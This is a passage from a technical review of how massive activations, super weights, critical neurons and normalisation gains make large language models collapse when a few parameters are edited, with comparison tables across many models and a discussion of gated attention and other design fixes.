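| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 0.01 |

Removing the massive activations barely changed perplexity in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, and OLMo-2-7B had none to remove. Setting the activations to their mean did almost no harm in any model, as in LLaMA-2.

Neither family nor size predicts the damage. Gemma-3-4B was badly damaged, while the 1B and 12B versions hardly changed. Most models without a gate matrix in their feed-forward blocks were unharmed, but Falcon-7B's perplexity rose tenfold even though it has no gate. Phi-4 was almost unaffected despite having one.

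Owen and colleagues found a weak pattern in which zeroing the activations tends to do more harm when they rise sharply in the first few layers, stay nearly constant and then fall sharply at the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. In Falcon-7B the rise and fall are slightly more gradual, and zeroing did moderate damage. In Falcon-2-11B the activations grow in several steps through the middle layers, and zeroing them had little effect. Gemma-7B is an exception, since its activations spike in the last layer and yet zeroing them was disastrous.

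The team zeroed the activations at only one layer, which may explain part of this pattern. If a single block creates the activations, this edit removes them, but if several blocks build them up, later blocks can restore much of their value. Later blocks may therefore have rebuilt the massive activations in Falcon-2-11B, so the small effect there doesn't show that the model can do without them.

The Gemma results also depend on the start token. Without it, the unedited Gemma-7B has a perplexity of 311 million on WikiText, and Gemma-2-9B's perplexity rises from 6.38 to 122.6. Neither model has massive activations when the token is missing. LLaMA-2-7B still has a perplexity of 5.12 without the token, because it creates massive activations at whatever token comes first. Removing the start token, which carries Gemma-2-9B's massive activations, therefore damages the model even though setting those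 activations to zero does it little harm.

### A handful of critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for the smallest set of neurons whose removal causes collapse. Using one 30-token text, they added random noise to its token vectors 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their values changed on average. They then set one more neuron at a time to 0, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity on the text had risen at least tenfold.

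Most of the critical neurons were in the down matrices of the first and last layers. A neuron there is apparently one output of the matrix, so masking it removes everything that one feed-forward block adds to one channel. Zeroing a super weight is a smaller edit because it removes only one term from the sum that produces an output. The table shows the range of results on WikiText.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
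|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1,580,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct | 13 | 8.46 | 2,670,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Qin and colleagues describe the phenomenon as universal, but Qwen2.5-32B only just met their criterion. When they required a hundredfold rise, masking even 1,000 neurons in that model was not enough. They also put the number of neurons in the 72B model at over 1.1 billion. Its attention and feed-forward matrices have only about 7 million outputs in total, though three is still a tiny share of that.

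The collapse came only when all of a model's critical neurons were masked. When asked for the capital of France, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one of its three critical neurons masked, 46% with two, and 0.0005% with all three, which ranked it below 30,697 other tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, the team tested every subset of the four critical neurons. Masking all four raised perplexity from 17.9 to 1,585,571, but masking any three never raised it above 25, and masking any one never raised it above 18.5.

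The reason may be that several of these neurons write massive activations to the same token. If so, any one that remains could still dominate the root mean square and keep the token's ordinary channels small, and this effect would disappear only when all of them were removed. Qin and colleagues did not test this, though they suggest looking for a link with attention sinks. The result is evidence against a super weight among the entries that feed these four outputs in Llama-3.2-1B, because removing any one output entirely had almost no effect.

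The team also multiplied the critical neurons' values by various factors instead of removing them. In Llama-3.3-70B, a factor of 0.8 left perplexity at 5.5 and a factor of 0.5 raised it only to 6.1, but a factor of 0.3 raised it to 2,194. A factor of 5 raised perplexity to 1,296 in this model, but only from 8.0 to 12.5 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. These models therefore tolerate moderate errors in their critical neurons. The Fudan experiments could not show the same for a gain because their smallest change was fourfold.

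Further training seems to leave the critical parts where they are. Masking the seven neurons identified in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also raised the perplexity of the base models Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B above 20 million. Yu and colleagues found the super weights of Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B at the same coordinates in versions trained to follow instructions.

### Precision and normalisation checks

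Very large values can overflow or lose accuracy in 16-bit arithmetic, so Qin and colleagues repeated the masking with 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, perplexity rose from 18.16 to 1.73 million at all three precisions, and the results for two Llama models were equally stable across precisions. Rounding and overflow therefore do not cause the collapse. The team also concluded that the neurons' values are not outliers, but this does not follow, because an extreme value is extreme at any precision.

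Their tests of normalisation are less informative. They masked the four critical neurons of Llama-3.2-1B and removed the normalisation from one layer at a time. Perplexity stayed between about 67,000 and 3.8 million, which the team took as evidence that unstable normalisation does not cause the collapse. But they do not report perplexity for a model with a normaliser removed and its critical neurons intact. Removing a normaliser may itself destroy perplexity, in which case the test could not have shown a recovery.

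They also report that masking changed the "RMSNorm values" by an average of exactly 0 in every test. If these values are the gains, masking neurons could not have changed them. If they are the modules' outputs, a change of exactly 0 is hard to reconcile with such different predictions. Neither check shows whether resetting a gain would break these models.

### Where removing single weights replicates

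In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), three researchers at Amazon Web Services zeroed individual matrix entries in ten models. For five of the models, they used known super weights, which Yu and colleagues locate by spikes in activations. The accuracy in the table is for ARC-Easy, a set of science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Entries zeroed | WikiText perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
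|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 to infinite | 80.3% to 25.6% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 to 47,951 | 60.6% to 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 to 42,024 | 73.3% to 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 to infinite | 80.8% to 25.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 to 3,543 | 81.9% to 34.3% |

Mistral-7B is the clearest case, because the Amazon team changed just one of its roughly 7 billion parameters. The Llama-3-8B coordinates are harder to trace, because the team credits them to Yu and colleagues, whose 2024 directory covers nine models but not Llama-3-8B. OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy despite a perplexity of 42,024, perhaps because choosing the likeliest of four answers is easier than predicting running text.

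For the other five models, the team zeroed the two largest entries it could find. This had no effect on Gemma-2-9B-it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. According to the paper's abstract, the degradation "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because a weight's size does not reliably indicate its importance, as Yu and colleagues had already shown in LLaMA-7B. The Amazon team acknowledges that its search may have missed critical weights that the activation method would find, but the team did not use that method to look for super weights in these five models.

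Other edits do break some of the same models. The table compares three kinds of edit, with the number of masked neurons in brackets. The teams measured perplexity differently and, for some models, used different versions (base or instruction-tuned), so perplexities can be compared only within a cell.

| Model | Two largest weights zeroed | Massive activations zeroed (Owen and colleagues) | Critical neurons masked (Qin and colleagues) |
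|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.96 to 11.96 | 9.07 to 6,249 | 17.74 to 1,580,000 (4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.51 to 9.51 | 7.26 to 18,441 | 13.36 to 379,000 (4) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.21 to 12.21 | not tested | 12.37 to 401 (11) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.08 to 24.04 | 6.38 to 7.09 | not tested |

The two Llama models and Qwen2.5-1.5B are therefore fragile, although nobody has shown that changing one weight is enough to break them. The evidence for robustness is better for Gemma-2-9B, which withstood two different edits. Oh and colleagues had also found Gemma-2 hard to damage in 2024. Gemma-2-9B could still have a critical weight that no one has tested.

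Only an exhaustive search could rule out a critical weight. Such a search is impractical for billions of matrix entries but feasible for normalisation gains. Llama-3-8B has 65 normalisation modules with 4,096 gains each, or 266,240 in all. Resetting each gain to 1 in turn would take about seven and a half hours at ten short tests a second.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace each feed-forward block with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-30B-A3B produced repetitive, uninformative text after they removed three of its 6,144 experts, all of which have extreme outputs from their down matrices. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) identifies the same three experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3, both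 in that model and in a later version trained to follow instructions.

Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for single critical weights in four mixture-of-experts models. Activation spikes suggested candidates in all four, but zeroing them made only the Qwen3 model incoherent. Its critical weights were in the same three experts, one weight in each. The sample outputs exaggerate the damage somewhat, because Wesel generated them with unusually random word choice. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its reply immediately.

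Wesel suggests that Qwen3 is the exception because its training balances the work of the experts over a very large batch of text, which lets each expert specialise more. No one has tested this. In the other three models, large spikes remained after Wesel removed the candidates, but they no longer appeared at both the input and the output of the same down matrix. Wesel infers that the spikes may originate elsewhere and does not rule out that another search would find critical weights there.

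### Training only the largest weights

The Amazon team also tested whether critical weights are good ones to fine-tune. They trained selected weights in OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy and froze the rest.

| Weights trained in OLMo-1B | Number | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
| Largest weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Largest weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Largest weights and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,864 | 25.59% |
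| Random weights in the down matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the down matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training the largest weights left the model performing at chance, and the same happened to OLMo-7B. The loss on the training examples fell while perplexity on other text rose enormously. Training random weights in the same kind of matrix improved performance slightly, although the team ran this control only once. LoRA, which changes every entry of a matrix by training two small added matrices, worked best.

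The paper uses "super weights" for all the large weights, but Yu and colleagues found only two super weights in OLMo-1B. At least 98 of the 100 trained weights were therefore chosen for their size alone, and Yu and colleagues also found that removing the largest weights can be harmless. The experiment shows that training only the large weights works badly, but it provides little evidence about the few weights whose removal destroys the model.

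According to the team, training fails because each large weight moves independently while the rest of its row and column stays fixed, which breaks relations that the model learned in pretraining. They add that large weights produce large activations, which produce large gradients and so larger updates. The link from large gradients to larger updates is doubtful, because their optimiser, a variant of Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.

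The changes were modest. The run made about 420 updates at a learning rate of 0.0001, which can move a weight by roughly 0.04 in total. The large weights averaged about 0.2 in size and changed by 8% on average. A random weight that moved equally far would change by several times its own value, yet the random control did no harm. The large weights probably matter because strong signals pass through them, so a small change to each adds up to a large change in the output. A lower learning rate might have avoided the collapse, but the team reports results for only one rate.

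## 2026: why the layer and the channel matter

Experiments showing that small edits break many models do not explain why the gain of channel 2100 in LLaMA-2-13B matters in layer 1 but not in layer 0. The algebra of RMSNorm explains part of the difference. Work published in 2026 describes in detail how extreme channels arise, but it places the decisive step in layer 3, two layers after the harmful edit.

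### The direct effect of an edit

The formula for a reset extends to any edit. If gain $g_j$ changes by an amount $D$, and $n_{t,j}$ is the channel's normalised value for token $t$, then the token's query, key and value change by

$$\Delta q_t = D\,n_{t,j}\,W^Q_j, \qquad \Delta k_t = D\,n_{t,j}\,W^K_j, \qquad \Delta v_t = D\,n_{t,j}\,W^V_j,$$

where $W^Q_j$, $W^K_j$ and $W^V_j$ are the rows of the three matrices that belong to channel $j$. The damage therefore depends on how far the gain moves, how large the channel is after normalisation, how large its rows are, and how much the later layers rely on what the block normally produces.

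Attention scores change in a more complicated way because the gain enters both the query and the key. Before the usual scaling, the score that token $t$ gives to token $u$ changes by

$$D\,n_{t,j}\,(W^Q_j \cdot k_u) \;+\; D\,n_{u,j}\,(q_t \cdot W^K_j) \;+\; D^2\,n_{t,j}\,n_{u,j}\,(W^Q_j \cdot W^K_j).$$

(LLaMA also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. This alters the dot products but not the powers of $D$.)

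The table uses an assumed trained gain of 0.02, chosen only for illustration. It shows how the edits by Zhao and colleagues would change the channel's contribution to the values and the part of an attention score that comes from the channel through both the query and the key.

| Edit | New gain | $D$ | Contribution to values | Channel's own query–key term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 4 | 0.08 | 0.06 | × 4 | × 16 |
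| Multiply by 10 | 0.2 | 0.18 | × 10 | × 100 |
| Reset to 1 | 1 | 0.98 | × 50 | × 2,500 |

If the channel's own term originally added 0.01 to a score, it adds 1 after the tenfold increase and 25 after the reset. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, the favoured token's attention weight grows by a factor of about 2.7 in the first case and 70 billion in the second, relative to a token whose value in this channel is zero. A term that was negligible in the trained model can therefore dominate a whole attention head.

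Adding the same amount to all of one query's scores doesn't change the softmax output, so the amplified channel's own term can redirect attention only if the channel's normalised value differs between tokens, or through the rotation. But the amplified channel changes the value vectors even if it is the same in every token.

### Estimating the trained gain

The reset did more damage than the tenfold increase, which already pointed to a trained gain below 0.1, provided that the gain is positive and that larger changes do more damage. (Under the same assumption about damage, a negative gain would have to lie between −0.125 and 0.)

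The three edits allow a rough estimate of the gain's trained value, $g$. The fourfold edit added 3.8 nats to the loss, the tenfold edit 6.6 and the reset 9.6. The fourfold edit changed the gain by $3g$ and the tenfold edit by $9g$, so tripling the change added about 2.8 nats. If that trend continued, the reset changed the gain by about $28g$, which puts $g$ near 0.03. This estimate relies on only three measurements, and the true value is smaller if the loss climbs more slowly as the model approaches total failure.

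No publication appears to give the actual number, perhaps partly because researchers who study a model's internals often remove the gains first. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), which covers all three sizes of LLaMA-2, absorbs them into the next matrices before the analysis.

Measurements in other models make a small gain plausible. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined channels whose values are large in most tokens, which they call residual sinks. Their gains were consistently far below average, in one example 0.006 against a mean of 1. They propose that the model uses such a channel to control the size of the others. A large value in the channel raises the root mean square and so shrinks every other channel, while the tiny gain keeps that value out of the block's input.

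This would explain why a reset is so destructive. If one channel of a token vector is ten times as large as all the others combined, a gain of 0.006 on that channel and 1 on the rest reduces the outlier to a few per cent of what the block receives. Resetting its gain to 1 leaves the other channels unchanged but makes the outlier ten times as large as all of them together, so the block receives mostly a signal that the model had learned to suppress.

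The evidence is indirect because Qiu and colleagues did not measure LLaMA-2-13B, and because massive activations in that model occur only in the first token. But the two kinds of outlier can share a channel. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, channel 1423 has large values in most tokens and exceeds 1,000 in the first.

Gains can also be very large. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that they generally grow with depth and often reach about 100 in models with softmax attention. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the first outlier channels to the normaliser at the start of layer 0. In that study, the normaliser's division created no new outlier channels, but its gains could, because only the gains treat channels differently. Resetting a gain to 1 may therefore amplify a channel a hundredfold or reduce it to almost nothing, depending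 on the gain's original value.

The small gain is more likely a response to an extreme channel than its cause. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), GPT-2 models still developed outlier activations when all channels shared a single gain.

### What the harmless edits rule out

The pairs of edits allow a firmer conclusion about layer 0, because at least one of the two edits, resetting a gain to 1 or multiplying it by 10, must change the gain by at least 0.9. A gain near 1 hardly changes when reset but changes by about 9 when multiplied, while a gain near 0 changes by about 1 when reset. The two changes are equal, at 0.9, when the gain is 0.1.

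At least one of the edits in layer 0 therefore moved the gain of channel 2100 by 0.9 or more, and perplexity changed by only 0.001. The same holds for channels 2800 and 4200 in layer 1. But if the trained gain of channel 2100 in layer 1 was positive and below 0.1, the fourfold increase moved it by less than 0.3 and still raised perplexity to 257.7.

Different starting gains alone therefore cannot explain the contrast. Channel 2100 must have a larger normalised value in layer 1 than in layer 0, or larger matrix rows, or the later layers must be more sensitive to errors there. We cannot tell which from the perplexities, but the 2026 studies of massive activations are relevant to the normalised value and the later layers' sensitivity.

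### The first token's fixed path

The most complete account of how massive activations form comes from Sun and colleagues at New York University, in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Because the first token can attend only to itself, its attention weight is 1 in every head whatever the scores are, and the queries and keys have no effect on it. The attention block reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix:

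$$F_{\text{attn}}(n) = n\sum_{h} W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)},$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, and $W_V^{(h)}$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ are each head's value and output matrices. The first token therefore goes through the same computation in every text.

When the team put each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2-13B's vocabulary in first position, 31,889 developed massive activations through this path. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Across the models tested, the tokens that did not develop them in first position were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose vectors had hardly changed from their starting values.

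The massive activations themselves come from the step-up block, the early feed-forward block that adds them to the stream. A feed-forward block multiplies two results that both depend on its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. In LLaMA-2-7B, the team found that the block's nonlinear function leaves the first token's values almost unchanged. The output in channel $k$ is then approximately a quadratic form with a matrix $S_k$, and for the extreme channels one direction $s$ accounts for nearly all of that matrix:

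$$y_k \approx n^{\top} S_k\, n \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot n)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta .$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the strength of the amplification, $d$ the number of channels and $\theta$ the angle between the token's normalised vector and $s$. (The paper prints the last expression without the squares.) If a token's cosine with $s$ is a tenth of the first token's, its activation is a hundredth as large, which is why so few tokens are affected.

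All the extreme channels share nearly the same $s$, so they rise together and keep a fixed ratio, about 1.6 between channels 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA-2-13B. The unusually strong amplification appears only in the blocks that create massive activations and those that cancel them near the end of the network.

### A single channel as the trigger

The approximation behind this formula does not hold widely. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked six models from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families and found that the nonlinear function was nearly inactive in only one. They instead describe one channel of the step-up block's input as switching the massive activations on.

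In Llama-3.2-1B, this is channel 894 at the feed-forward block of layer 1. The team fed the model short sequences of random tokens. In one sequence, channel 894 had a value of 8.807 at the first token, where all other channels were below 2 in magnitude. At the four later tokens, channel 894 ranged from −0.763 to 1.029, and none of those tokens developed massive activations.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the channel was enough on its own by giving the block random vectors with no connection to language. Massive activations appeared in the output when they moved the largest value into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or 1742. The strongest output grew from about 40 to about 400 as they drew the vectors from distributions with larger extremes.

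The algebra explains the growth. Let $x$ be the value in the trigger channel $i$, with everything else held fixed. As $x$ becomes large and positive, each neuron with a positive gate weight for that channel contributes in proportion to $x^2$, while neurons with a negative gate weight shut off:

$$y \approx x^2 \sum_{m:\; G_{mi} > 0} G_{mi}\, U_{mi}\, w_m .$$

Here $G_{mi}$ and $U_{mi}$ are the gate and up weights from channel $i$ to neuron $m$, and $w_m$ is the vector that neuron $m$ writes to the stream. For channel 894, one of the 8,192 neurons accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the neurons' squared contributions. The block's output is therefore almost a multiple of that neuron's vector, whose few large entries are in the channels with massive activations.

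The two accounts may be more similar than they look. If the direction $s$ points mostly along one channel, aligning with $s$ means having a large value in that channel.

Mao and colleagues measure $x$ after the gain, so $x = g_i n_i$ and the output grows with the square of the gain. This suggests looking for a critical gain in a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, at channel 894 in the normaliser before the feed-forward block of layer 1. Multiplying that gain by 10 would raise the highest value among the ordinary tokens above from 1.029 to 10.29, past the level at which the first token develops massive activations. Setting the gain to 0 might prevent massive activations, and Owen and colleagues had already shown that this model fails without them. No one appears to have published a test of either change.

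### Gains at the layer where massive activations emerge

The gains before the step-up block also contribute. Division by the root mean square gives every token's vector the same length, so any difference in length after the gains are applied must come from which channels each vector occupies. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Zeru Shi and four co-authors measured this in Qwen3-4B. At the layer where massive activations emerge, the gains before the feed-forward block stretched the first token's vector far more than those of other tokens, because more of that vector lay in the channels with the largest gains.

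When they removed this normaliser, the massive activations became much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, some raised values appeared in the middle layers and then faded.

The effect of the gains is less distinctive in other families. In Qwen3 models, the first token's vector is longest after normalisation at the layer where massive activations emerge, whereas in Llama 3.1 and Mistral it keeps growing in later layers.

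### Where the mechanism predicts sensitive gains

Once the first token has its massive activations, its normalised vector is almost constant. The New York team showed that its key is then a combination of only a few matrix rows, those of the extreme channels. With the average activations of LLaMA-2-13B, and with the gains written out,

$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx -61\,g_{2100}\,W^K_{2100} \;-\; 38\,g_{4743}\,W^K_{4743},$$

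where the gains and rows belong to whichever later layer is computing the key.

Two gains per layer thus largely determine the key that receives most of the attention in the model. If one of them is 0.02, resetting it to 1 multiplies its channel's contribution to the key by 50. Since massive activations last from the output of layer 3 almost to the end of the network, this account predicts that the gain of channel 2100 is sensitive in about 35 attention blocks. The Fudan group did not test that gain in any of these blocks.

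### Gain size and activation size

The same formula suggests that a channel's importance depends on the product of its gain and its normalised value. In the example above, a massive activation of −61 with a gain of 0.02 contributes −1.2, which is still much larger in magnitude than the 0.02 contributed by an ordinary channel with a normalised value of 0.02 and a gain of 1.

A masking experiment in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* is consistent with this account. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the team set some of the first token's channels to 0 in the input to attention, in the layers after massive activations emerge. They chose the channels by gain size, by activation size or at random. The table gives accuracy on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning with two answer choices per question, and ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions, mostly with four choices.

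| Channels masked in the first token | PIQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30% | 86.69% |
| Largest gains | 81.03% | 87.54% |
| Random | 56.02% | 57.52% |
| Largest activations | 49.24% | 29.10% |
| All | 49.44% | 29.66% |

The partial masks covered half of all channels for PIQA and a tenth for ARC-Challenge. Masking the largest activations did as much damage as masking the whole vector, while masking the largest gains did no damage. The slight improvement from masking the largest gains is not convincing, because the team picked the mask size that scored best on each test, and PIQA has only about 1,800 questions.

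Accuracy stayed near its original level (81.01% and 86.25%) even when the team masked the 70% of channels with the largest gains, so the essential channels must be among the 30% with the smallest gains. If these are the channels with massive activations, as the other rows suggest, Qwen3-4B follows the same pattern as the models that Qiu and colleagues measured.

This casts doubt on the team's explanation that channels with large gains reinforce the dominant part of the first token's vector, so that masking them makes attention more flexible. If the mask had removed the dominant channels, accuracy should have collapsed, as it did with the activation-based mask. It is more likely that the mask removed channels that were already close to zero after normalisation.

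The result is harder to interpret because the random mask also did serious harm, perhaps because a random selection sometimes includes an essential channel. Masking half the channels is also a crude test, and it removes them at a single token, whereas the gain edits in LLaMA-2-13B apparently amplified a channel in every token.

### The gap between layer 1 and layer 3

The 2026 mechanism still does not explain the effect of editing the critical gain in LLaMA-2-13B. The New York team also places that model's step-up block in layer 3, and four blocks separate it from the attention block that the critical gain feeds. The gap would be much smaller in LLaMA-2-7B, where the step-up block comes directly after the attention block of layer 1, but no one has published gain edits for that model.

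Several explanations are possible, and all of them are untested.

Channel 2100 may be close to zero in the token's initial vector, which is the only input to the attention block in layer 0. The two blocks of layer 0 could then make the channel fairly large, and a small gain in layer 1 may suppress it. This would explain the contrast between the layers and why the edits to channels 2800 and 4200 were harmless.

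Two observations seem to count against this, but neither rules it out. According to the New York team, tokens that later develop massive activations look ordinary until the step-up block. That excludes an early spike in the first token alone, but not a channel that is moderately large in every token. In 2024, Sun and colleagues found that channel 2100 was not among the 25 channels of LLaMA-2-13B that are large in many tokens. But they counted only channels that exceeded 6 in more than a quarter of the layers, which would leave out a channel that was prominent only in layers 1 to 3. A value well below 6 could also be large after normalisation in the early layers, because the stream's values are still small there.

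The reset might instead push the first token off its fixed path. In layer 1, the reset adds $D\,n_j$ times one row of the fixed matrix to the first token's vector. If the vector reaches layer 3 at the wrong angle, the step-up block produces weaker massive activations or none, and the later layers lose the constant they depend on.

The diversion would have to cut the cosine to less than a tenth of its normal value before the first token began to look ordinary. If both massive activations shrank to a tenth of their usual size, the divisor would shrink too. With ordinary values of about 0.4, the normalised activations would still be about −60 and −37, compared with −61 and −38 before. Even at one hundredth of the usual size, they would be about −28 and −17. Losing one of the two channels does not seem to be enough either. When Zhao and colleagues overwrote everything the blocks add to channel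 2100, in all 40 layers, perplexity rose only to 22.

The reset could also do the opposite and push ordinary tokens onto the first token's path. The New York team found that something similar happens naturally in some models, where the vectors for full stops and newlines nearly line up with the gains of the early attention blocks. These vectors are unusually long after normalisation, and the tokens attend mostly to themselves and so develop massive activations, as the first token does. This is the closest the 2026 studies come to a role for gains in early attention. LLaMA-2-13B normally has massive activations only in the first token, but a much larger gain might extend them to other tokens.

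Finally, the damage may come from attention in layer 1 rather than from massive activations. After the reset, channel 2100 could dominate the layer's attention scores, so that every token attends to whichever earlier token has the most extreme value in that channel. Each head's output would also gain a multiple of the same vector, $W^V_{2100}$, for every token. If these additions were large, they would raise the root mean square in the following blocks and shrink the information in all other channels. This would be more likely if channel 2100 already had a large value early on, so the first explanation and this one could both be true.

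Researchers should first measure the normalised value of channel 2100 before attention in layers 0 and 1, for every token of an ordinary text. Together with the trained gain and the sizes of the matrix rows, this value would show whether the channel is already prominent. To distinguish a diverted first token from flooded scores, researchers could restore the massive activations after layer 3 and also run other tests. Two of the other tests fold the gain into the three matrices so that each matrix can be edited separately.

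| Test in LLaMA-2-13B | If the first token is diverted | If attention scores are flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Run a single token through the edited model | Massive activations after layer 3 shrink or vanish | Massive activations stay about the same |
| Apply the reset only to the query and key matrices | Little damage | Most of the damage |
| Apply the reset only to the value matrix, for the first token | Most of the damage | Little damage |

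In the query-and-key test, the edit in layer 1 cannot change the first token's vector in any layer, because that token can attend only to itself. Its massive activations would stay the same, and any damage would have to come through the attention of later tokens. If only the edit to the later tokens' values did harm, the cause would be the vector that the heads add to every token. If massive activations appeared after layer 3 in tokens that normally have none, the reset would have made the model process those tokens as it normally processes the first one.

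## 2025–2026: training and design choices that change gains and extreme channels

Setting the massive activations of LLaMA-2 to zero makes the model collapse, but this shows only that the trained model depends on them. A model trained differently might predict text equally well without ever developing any. To test this, Sun and colleagues at New York University trained LLaMA-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one setting at a time. They reported in March 2026 that the largest activation varied more than 400-fold between models with nearly the same perplexity.

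### Large activations and good predictions

Each standard model had 32 layers and 4,096 channels. The team reports a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but the appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, a total of 10 billion. The table shows perplexity on web text, the largest activation, and the share of attention heads with a sink, identified by Gu and colleagues' 30% threshold.

| Design or setting | Perplexity | Largest activation | Heads with a sink |
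|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| Sandwich norm, query–key variant | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 | 33.8% |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 1,848 | 63.3% |
| Loss computed only on tokens 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 42,365 | 8.0% |

Sandwich norm keeps the normaliser before each block and adds another at the block's output. Dividing a vector of 4,096 channels by its root mean square limits every value to at most 64, so the output normaliser would need a gain of at least about 60 on a channel for the block to add 3,818 to it. The query–key variant normalises the queries and keys instead of the attention block's whole input.

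DynamicTanh replaces the normaliser with a function that treats each channel separately:

$$\text{DyT}(x)_i = \gamma_i \tanh(\alpha x_i) + \beta_i .$$

Because tanh's output stays between −1 and 1, a huge input has hardly more effect than a fairly large one. DynamicTanh also has no shared divisor, so an extreme channel cannot shrink the others. The model with DynamicTanh still used the first token as a sink, but it no longer needed a massive activation to do so.

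Training without weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at every step, tripled the largest activation and raised perplexity. Longer training halved the largest activation and lowered perplexity.

The tables include no repeated runs, and a perplexity difference of 0.1, about 0.01 nats, is too small to rank the designs. The differences in peak size are harder to attribute to chance, because when the team varied the learning rate 16-fold, the peak stayed between 1,447 and 3,818, far above the query–key variant's peak of 92.

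Massive activations can form without the gate matrix in the feed-forward block. With an older design that lacks this matrix, the largest activation was still 3,369 and perplexity was again 10.1.

### Gated attention

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to stay quiet, a direct way of doing so should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave each head a gate. They multiplied the head's output $Y$, channel by channel, by numbers between 0 and 1:

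$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here $X$ is the normalised input to the attention block, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The gate can now reduce a head's output to near zero for tokens where that output isn't useful.

The team trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The largest activation in the table is each layer's maximum, averaged over the layers.

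| Gate | Largest activation | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On the values | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the head's output, the same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the head's output, never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The best gate added 201 million parameters, but size alone does not explain the improvement. Using the same number of parameters for extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The gate seems to reduce the extreme values because it can close. Its average setting was 0.116, and keeping it at or above 0.5 brought back both the large activations and the sink.

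The New York team got similar results in its 7-billion-parameter models. A separate gate for each channel reduced the largest activation to 202 and the share of heads with a sink to 4.5%, with a perplexity of 10.0. Gates that did not depend on the token's current vector left the largest activation between 1,755 and 1,966.

Gated attention is now in wide use. Alibaba has used it from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post about software for running that model.

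However, it does not remove every kind of extreme channel. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu and colleagues found no prominent massive activations in Qwen3-Next, an earlier model with gated attention, and the largest value in its residual stream was 38.5. Yet channel 1572 was consistently much larger than the others across tokens. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI that uses learned sinks instead of gates, also has such channels but no massive activations.

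These remaining channels matter for single-gain edits because their gains are very small. In one of the group's models with gated attention, the gain of channel 304 fell as low as 0.004. Resetting that gain to 1 would amplify the channel 250-fold. A model can therefore lose its massive activations and still have the kind of gain that may have made LLaMA-2-13B fragile.

### The cost of preventing extreme values

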